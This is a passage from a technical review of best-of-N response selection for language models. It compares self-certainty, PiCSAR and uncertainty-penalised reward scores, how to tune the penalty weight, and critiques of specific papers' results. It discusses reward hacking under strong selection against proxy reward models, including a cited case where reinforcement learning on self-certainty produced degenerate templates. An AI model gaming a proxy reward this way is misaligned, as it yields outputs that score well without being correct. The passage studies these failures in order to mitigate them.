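How self-certainty compares with reward models depends on whether the reward models suit the task. The 7-billion-parameter process reward model, built for mathematics, was the best method on GSM8K by 4 points but did worse than a majority vote on CRUXEval-O. The general outcome reward model, with 3 billion parameters, dropped in accuracy on CRUXEval-O from 42.0% at N = 8 to 39.6% at N = 64, below the accuracy of taking the first answer. Self-certainty beat it there by 6 points, which suggests that the generator's confidence can be a useful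 fallback when a reward model is used outside its field.

### Choosing by the probability of the reasoning

Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, rank responses by how probable the language model considers both the reasoning and the answer. The score is

log p(r | x) + log p(y | a, r, x)

where x is the prompt, r the reasoning, y the final answer and a an added instruction to state the answer. The first term adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the reasoning. The second comes from an extra pass through the model after it has read the reasoning and the instruction.

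The value −log p measures how improbable one response is under the model, while entropy is the average of −log p over all the responses the model might write. A penalty on −log p is therefore not quite an entropy penalty, since a response can be very probable even if the model's distribution has high entropy.

The first term usually dominates. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the first term averaged −45.8 for correct responses and −67.4 for incorrect ones, while the second averaged −4.2 and −5.8. The table compares the full score with its parts for this model, in percent. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions with four options each, so guessing would give about 25%.

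| Selection rule | MATH500, N = 6 | MATH500, N = 32 | GPQA, N = 6 | GPQA, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.3 | 50.1 | 26.1 | 26.7 |
| Self-certainty | 51.0 | 51.1 | 26.5 | 26.3 |
| Answer probability only | 49.3 | 50.2 | 28.6 | 29.5 |
| Reasoning probability, total | 53.1 | 51.5 | 29.1 | 32.5 |
| Reasoning probability, average per token | 50.7 | 47.1 | 22.1 | 18.4 |
| PiCSAR | 53.3 | 53.9 | 29.8 | 33.7 |
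| At least one candidate correct | 72.8 | 82.2 | 65.8 | 92.8 |

PiCSAR was the best selection rule in every column, and it beat majority voting in most tests with other models. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and six candidates, it solved 61.1% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 47.8% for majority voting. That test has only 30 problems, so the difference is four problems per run, averaged over three runs.

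The weak results for majority voting call for caution. Kang and colleagues found that a vote among eight responses raised the same Llama model's accuracy on MATH from 49.1% to 58.6%. In the PiCSAR experiments, a vote among six gave 46.3%, below the roughly 50% from greedy decoding. The studies may differ in how they extract answers or treat unfinished responses. If voting had worked as well in the PiCSAR experiments as it did for Kang and colleagues, PiCSAR's lead on MATH500 would probably disappear.

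Because every token's log-probability is zero or negative, adding them up penalises long responses. This often helps, since wrong responses tend to be longer. On the 2025 AIME problems, wrong responses from the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 15,761 tokens and correct ones 5,651. Some of PiCSAR's success may therefore come from preferring short responses. Comparing it with a rule that picks the shortest response would show how much the probabilities add, but the main comparisons don't include such a rule.

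Leang and colleagues tested a version that averages the first term over tokens, and report that it beat the original in 20 of 40 comparisons. But some of the figures for this version can't be right. Its reported accuracy on MATH500 with one reasoning model is 89.7%, although only 84.0% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates. Several of its results are also identical for two different language models, including the error ranges. These results are therefore weak evidence that length doesn't matter.

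Leang and colleagues also report that PiCSAR matches and sometimes beats two trained reward models on MATH500 and GSM8K. This suggests that generator probabilities can replace a reward model on some maths tasks, but it doesn't suggest that subtracting uncertainty from a reward model's score would improve that score.

### Confident errors

Generator confidence is subject to the same selection bias as a reward score. In the table above, selecting by average probability per token became less accurate on both benchmarks when N rose from 6 to 32. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell to 18.4%, well below random guessing, although nearly every question had a correct answer among the candidates.

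Kang and colleagues found an even larger drop when they grouped responses by final answer and chose the answer with the highest average self-certainty. On MATH, accuracy was 46.9% with N = 8 and 32.9% with N = 64, about 16 points lower than taking the first answer. An average over 30 responses is fairly stable, but an answer that appears only once has an average based on one response. As N grows, more of these one-off answers appear, and the one with the highest self-certainty is chosen. Summing self-certainty instead of averaging it gave 63.5% at N = 64, because each response that gives a common answer adds to that answer's total.

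Many responses are wrong even when both of PiCSAR's confidence terms are high. Leang and colleagues found this using Llama-3.1-8B with six candidates, dividing responses to MATH500 into four groups by whether each term was above or below its median.

| Reasoning probability | Answer probability | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 71.7% |
| High | Low | 62.2% |
| Low | High | 39.0% |
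| Low | Low | 31.6% |

More than a quarter of the responses in the most confident group were wrong. The differences between groups also overstate how useful confidence is for choosing among candidates, because the groups mix easy problems, on which a model tends to be confident and correct, with hard ones. The gains from actual selection are better evidence, and they are much smaller than the gap between 71.7% and 31.6%.

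When *Two is better than one* (2026) used self-certainty as the only reward in reinforcement learning, the language model ended up writing templates of about 100 tokens with almost no entropy. Penalising entropy in best-of-N selection doesn't train the model, so it can't have as extreme an effect, but it still favours such text when it appears among the candidates.

Two other training methods use uncertainty, but their results are not evidence about selecting among finished responses. *Maximizing Confidence Alone* (2025) rewards a language model for lowering the entropy of its own output. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces the influence of uncertain preference pairs on training.

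### Combining confidence with a reward score

Generator confidence could still improve a reward model's ranking if their errors differ. One could test this by comparing ranking by μ + λc with ranking by μ alone, where μ is the reward model's score and c is the generator's confidence. The limited search found no clear test of this in 2026 either.

Recent papers mostly use confidence in place of a reward score. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) includes self-certainty and Borda voting as baselines, and calculates confidence with either the small model that wrote the responses or a larger one. *ETS* (2026), a method for steering generation towards high-reward text, lists log-probability, next-token entropy, self-certainty and agreement with the majority answer as alternative rewards. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) compares confidence-based rules for selecting among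 two, four or eight candidates. One rule measures how entropy varies over a response and gives no credit for entropy that stays constant, which may make a repetitive loop less likely to be selected.

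## How large should the penalty weight be?

Because λ converts uncertainty into reward, a value from one paper can be reused in another only if both papers measure uncertainty and reward in the same units. Coste and colleagues' weight of 0.5 multiplies a variance, while Wang and colleagues' weight of 0.4 multiplies a standard deviation on a different reward scale, so the two weights aren't comparable even though the numbers are close.

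The meaning of λ can change even within one paper, as it does between the two scoring rules of Li and colleagues. If the standard deviation of one step in a twenty-step solution rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the rule that averages standard deviations subtracts an extra 0.01λ. The rule that counts steps above a threshold subtracts an extra 0.05λ if the threshold lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and nothing extra otherwise.

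### Putting reward and uncertainty on the same scale

The usual remedy is to standardise both quantities by subtracting each one's average over a reference set of responses and dividing by its standard deviation. With λ = 1, an increase of one standard deviation in uncertainty then cancels an increase of one standard deviation in reward. Only the division can change which candidate wins, because subtracting the averages shifts every candidate's score by the same amount.

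The choice of reference set matters too. If it covers many prompts, the standard deviation includes differences between prompts, which never affect the choice among candidates for one prompt. Suppose that after standardising over all prompts, the candidates for a typical prompt have a standard deviation of 0.8 in reward but only 0.2 in uncertainty. A nominal weight of 1 then acts like a weight of 0.25.

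Dividing by the typical spread within a prompt avoids this. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does so for soft best-of-N, applied to models that control robots. Within sets of 75 candidates, scores typically lay 0.110 from their average when the researchers added noise to the model's output, and 0.025 and 0.023 from it under two kinds of error in the simulated dynamics. Without the division, the same setting would have favoured high scores more than four times as strongly in the first condition as in the other two. The researchers estimated each spread once and used it for every N, so that changing N didn't also change what the setting meant.

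### What the best weight depends on

The best weight between the two extremes, reward alone and uncertainty alone, depends on how much each quantity reveals about true reward.

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose that among the candidates for a prompt, true reward, the scorer's reward and U are jointly normal, and that the last two are standardised. Let a be the correlation of the scorer's reward with true reward, b the correlation of −U with true reward, and c the correlation of the scorer's reward with −U. As long as a is greater than cb, the best weight is

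λ = (b − ca) / (a − cb)

The best weight is the coefficient on −U divided by the coefficient on the score in a linear regression of true reward on both. If a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0, the best weight is 0.5. If the reward model is less reliable, so that a is 0.1 and the other values stay the same, the best weight rises to 2. If a falls to zero, the best rule is to select the response with the lowest uncertainty, whatever its score.

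A penalty can help even if uncertainty is unrelated to quality. Suppose b = 0 but high-scoring candidates tend to be more uncertain, so c = −0.3. The best weight is then 0.3, because U indicates which high scores are likely to be overestimates. The formula can also give a negative weight, in which case any penalty makes the choice worse on average.

In this model, the best weight doesn't depend on N. The selected response's expected advantage over an average one is the correlation between S and true reward, times the standard deviation of true reward, times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. N changes only the last factor, so the weight that gives the highest correlation is best at every N.

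Real reward models make rare, large errors that don't fit a normal distribution, and these can make the best weight depend on N. Suppose one response in 1,000 is a worthless text that scores 6 standard deviations above average and has an uncertainty 3 standard deviations above average. With N = 10, the candidates include such a text only 1% of the time, so a penalty is rarely needed to reject one. With N = 1,000, they include one 63% of the time, and the best ordinary candidate scores about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If that candidate has average uncertainty, λ must exceed (6 − 3.2)/3, or about 0.93, to reject the worthless text.

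### Tuning on held-out prompts

Since the correlations are rarely known in advance, a developer can choose λ by experiment.

1. Sample N responses to each of several hundred prompts, using the same N as in the finished system.
2. Calculate the expected reward and uncertainty of every response.
3. For each weight on a grid that includes zero and uncertainty alone, find the selected responses and average their true reward.
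4. Pick the weight with the highest average, and measure its benefit on new prompts.

Trying another weight takes almost no computation, because the responses and their scores stay the same. Labelling takes more work, but only candidates that win at some weight on the grid need a label, usually a handful per prompt. Soft best-of-N needs more labels because any candidate may be selected. The researchers in the robot study had to replay every candidate from the same starting state to obtain its true reward in the conditions with simulated dynamics errors. They compared settings by average true reward on held-out data and broke ties in favour of the setting less likely to select an unsafe action.

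The labels have to measure true reward, since tuning on the reward model's own score would always favour a weight of zero. A small tuning set also gives imprecise comparisons between weights. If two weights lead to different outcomes on 30 of 500 prompts, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a developer can't reliably tell which weight is better when their accuracies are one point apart.

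Including zero on the grid shows whether the penalty itself helps. In tests with 16 candidates on four maths benchmarks, Li and colleagues report average gains of 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard process reward model. But their method also changes how the model learns its expected reward, and the main comparison has no version with λ = 0, so the penalty's share of the gain is unknown.

Khalaf and colleagues tune the strength of selection instead. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of proxy and true rewards to find where true reward stops rising as selection gets stronger. For ordinary best-of-N, it returns the best N. For soft best-of-N, it keeps N fixed and returns the best setting for the random draw. The search is easy because, under their assumptions, true reward has at most one turning point.

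A sweep over λ has no such guarantee. As λ rises, the selected candidate might change twice, with true rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and then 0.9. Averaging over many prompts smooths out such jumps, but a developer should still test a wide range of weights instead of stopping at the first decline.

A developer can also tune N instead of adding a penalty. If true reward falls when N exceeds 32, the developer can sample only 32 responses, which takes less compute. A penalty is worth adding only if its best result beats plain best-of-N with the best choice of N.

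### A sweep on school maths

Yu and colleagues tested six weights with N from 1 to 512. Their U is the squared error of the second network described earlier, which predicts features from the reward model's first ten layers, rather than an entropy or a variance. They adapted the idea from curiosity methods in reinforcement learning, which reward an agent for reaching states where such a prediction fails. Yu and colleagues penalise the error instead and call their method "caution".

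The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main reward model was OASST, a small general-purpose scorer. The predictor was trained only on the language model's own responses to GSM8K training questions, so training required prompts but no labels. Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as computing the reward. Yu and colleagues standardised the reward and the penalty on a separate set of responses.

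The paper's formula is r − λU, but the experiments use λ as a mixing weight. In Yu and colleagues' plots, a weight of 0.8 means 80% penalty and 20% reward, and a weight of 1 means the penalty alone. If w is the mixing weight, the score is

(1 − w) × reward − w × U

which ranks candidates in the same way as the formula with λ = w/(1 − w). The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent. "Peak" is the best result at any N, and the last two columns replace the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialised network.

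| Mixing weight | Equivalent λ | Peak | N = 512 | Peak, random target | N = 512, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward only) | 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 | 78.9 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 79.5 | 72.5 | 78.7 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 78.1 | 74.9 |
| 1 (penalty only) | no limit | 81.3 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 72.9 |

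At N = 512, the best penalty weight raised accuracy by 9.8 points over plain best-of-N. The gain is 3.2 points when comparing each method's peak accuracy, which is fairer because a developer using plain best-of-N could have stopped at a smaller N.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need delicate tuning, which is true for mixing weights of 0.6 and above, where accuracy at N = 512 stays between 79.8% and 81.0%. But a weight of 0.2 recovers only 1.3 points. This difference matters to anyone repeating the experiment, because the paper's appendix gives the weight as 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in the table of settings (0.25 and 4 as multiples of the reward). The main results are close to the sweep's results at 0.8, so the researchers probably used 0.8.

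A best λ of 4 is surprisingly high for a correction to the reward. In the simple model above, with score and uncertainty uncorrelated, it would mean that U is four times as strongly correlated with a correct answer as the reward model's score is. The accuracy results also suggest that U is the better predictor. Selecting by the penalty alone was 8.6 points more accurate at N = 512 than selecting by the reward alone, and adding the reward to the penalty gained only another 1.2 points.

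The random target did much worse. It still raised accuracy at N = 512 by up to 3.7 points, but it lowered peak accuracy at every weight, so a developer would have done better to reduce N instead. Yu and colleagues infer that prediction error is useful only when the features are meaningful for the task.

Predictors that matched the reward model's features more closely also made worse penalties. Full-size predictors with a loss of 0.127 reached 78.4% and 80.2% accuracy at N = 512, while simpler ones with losses of 0.242 to 0.281 reached 81.3% to 82.2%. If a predictor also has low errors on unfamiliar text, the penalty there is small. Developers should therefore choose the predictor by the accuracy of the selected responses, not by its training loss.

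Yu and colleagues also compared their penalty on GSM8K with soft best-of-N, with the χ² method of Huang and colleagues, and with Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates for each prompt. They report that performance declined less at large N with the penalty than with these methods, and that combining the penalty with any of them was about as stable as using the penalty alone.

### The same weight on harder tasks

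Yu and colleagues also tested the GSM8K-trained predictor on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. Each cell gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at N = 512, in percent. The GSM8K figures differ slightly from those in the sweep.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
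| Penalty only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the penalty falls 1.5 points from its peak in Yu and colleagues' figures, although they write that it rises steadily with N. The 15.5% improvement they describe is relative, and it compares the penalised method's peak with plain best-of-N at N = 512. With both at N = 512, the gain is 9.6 points.

On the two harder benchmarks, the best rule used only the penalty and left out the reward. On BigBench-Hard at N = 512, including the reward scored 11.1 points lower than using the penalty alone. Yu and colleagues explain that the weight should be larger when the reward model is less reliable, which agrees with the regression formula. A weight tuned on one task can therefore be wrong for another, even when the reward and the penalty are both standardised.

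Much of the gain there comes from no longer following a bad reward model, and selecting a response at random would achieve that too. Random selection has the same accuracy as N = 1, which the paper shows only in plots. But all three rules give the same result with one candidate, and the peaks include N = 1, so the accuracy at N = 1 can't be higher than the lowest peak in each column (79.3%, 11.5% and 17.3%).

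Compared with these limits, the penalty alone at N = 512 beats random selection by at least 1.0 point on GSM8K, 0.4 on MATH-500 and 4.8 on BigBench-Hard. The MATH-500 gain is only two problems out of 500, well within the reported margin of error. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty clearly provides some information about which responses count as correct. The combined score's accuracy at N = 512 is below the limit on both harder benchmarks, so it may have done worse than random selection on them.

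### Errors or formatting?

The penalty may be detecting badly formatted answers instead of bad reasoning. Yu and colleagues prompted the language model to end its GSM8K responses with four hash signs followed by the final number. In one of their examples, a long response about laundry gives the wrong answer and leaves out the hash signs. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000 responses, and the combined score ranked it 996th. In another, a short, correct response about a pet shop ends in the required format, and the combined score moved it from 976th place to first.

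Two more examples each compare two responses to the same question. In both, the penalty favours a correct response with the hash signs over a wrong one without them, so the examples can't show whether the penalty responds to the error or to the missing format. A correct response without the hash signs, or a wrong one with them, would be more informative.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that most responses to easier problems contain the correct answer but don't all follow the format, and that the penalty alone at least filters out those that don't. Such a filter can raise measured accuracy without finding better reasoning. Suppose 85% of responses reach the right answer, 10% lack the hash signs regardless of whether they are right, and the grader rejects every response without them. Choosing a response at random then gives a measured accuracy of 76.5%, and choosing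 at random among those with the hash signs gives 85%.

The low scores on MATH-500 also suggest a problem with format or grading. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 49.1% of MATH problems with its first answer and 82.1% of GSM8K problems. With one response, the 3-billion-parameter model here solved at most 11.5% of MATH-500 problems and 79.3% of GSM8K problems. A smaller model should do worse on harder problems, but the gap is this large on only one benchmark, so the grader may have rejected many correct answers, or the 1,024-token limit may have cut many responses short.

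Better formatting is a real gain, because following the requested format is part of a good answer. But a developer could get the same gain with one line of code that discards candidates without the hash signs. The missing experiment would apply that filter first and then compare selection with and without the penalty. If formatting accounts for much of the gain, the best weight after filtering would probably be well below 4.

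The paper also does not compare its penalty with majority voting, which needs no reward model or predictor. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among 64 responses raised GSM8K accuracy by 8.9 points over the first answer. Yu and colleagues' penalty gained 3.3 points over plain best-of-N at its best N, though with a different language model and a much weaker reward model.

### The theorem and its assumptions

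Yu and colleagues also prove that a penalty of this kind beats plain best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each response is a vector drawn from a normal distribution, with a relevant part and an irrelevant part, z. True reward is a linear function of the relevant part. The reward model scores that part correctly but adds g · z, where g determines how strongly z affects the score.

The error g · z cannot exceed the length of g times the length of z. If U equals the length of z and λ equals the length of g, the penalised score therefore cannot exceed the true reward, which makes it a valid lower confidence bound. The theorem's weight depends on how strongly the reward model responds to irrelevant features, not on N.

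With this weight, the expected loss compared with the best candidate stays below a constant at every N. The best candidate's true reward grows roughly as √(2 log N), so the loss becomes negligible in proportion. Plain best-of-N loses a fixed share of the best candidate's true reward,

1 − 1/√(1 + ρ²)

where ρ is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of true reward. If the two are equal, the loss is 29% at every N.

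These assumptions don't match the experiments. Under plain best-of-N, true reward in this setting keeps rising with N, so the theorem doesn't describe the decline that the penalty is meant to prevent. The proof covers a predictor that imitates a randomly initialised network, which is the version that did poorly on GSM8K. It also assumes that the predictor's training data contain no irrelevant part, and its calculations are valid only if the relevant and irrelevant parts are independent, which the stated conditions don't ensure.

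The advantage may also appear only at a very large N. Suppose the irrelevant part has 1,000 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, g has length 1, and true reward has a standard deviation of 1. At N = 512, plain best-of-N loses about 0.9 on average, while the theorem guarantees only that the penalised rule loses at most about 25.

In this example, the penalised rule chooses a response whose true reward is roughly a tenth lower than that of plain best-of-N's choice, by a normal approximation. With so many dimensions, z has nearly the same length in every response (about 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7), and for any given length the reward model is as likely to underrate a response as to overrate it. The small differences in U are therefore unrelated to the error, and subtracting them only adds noise to the score.
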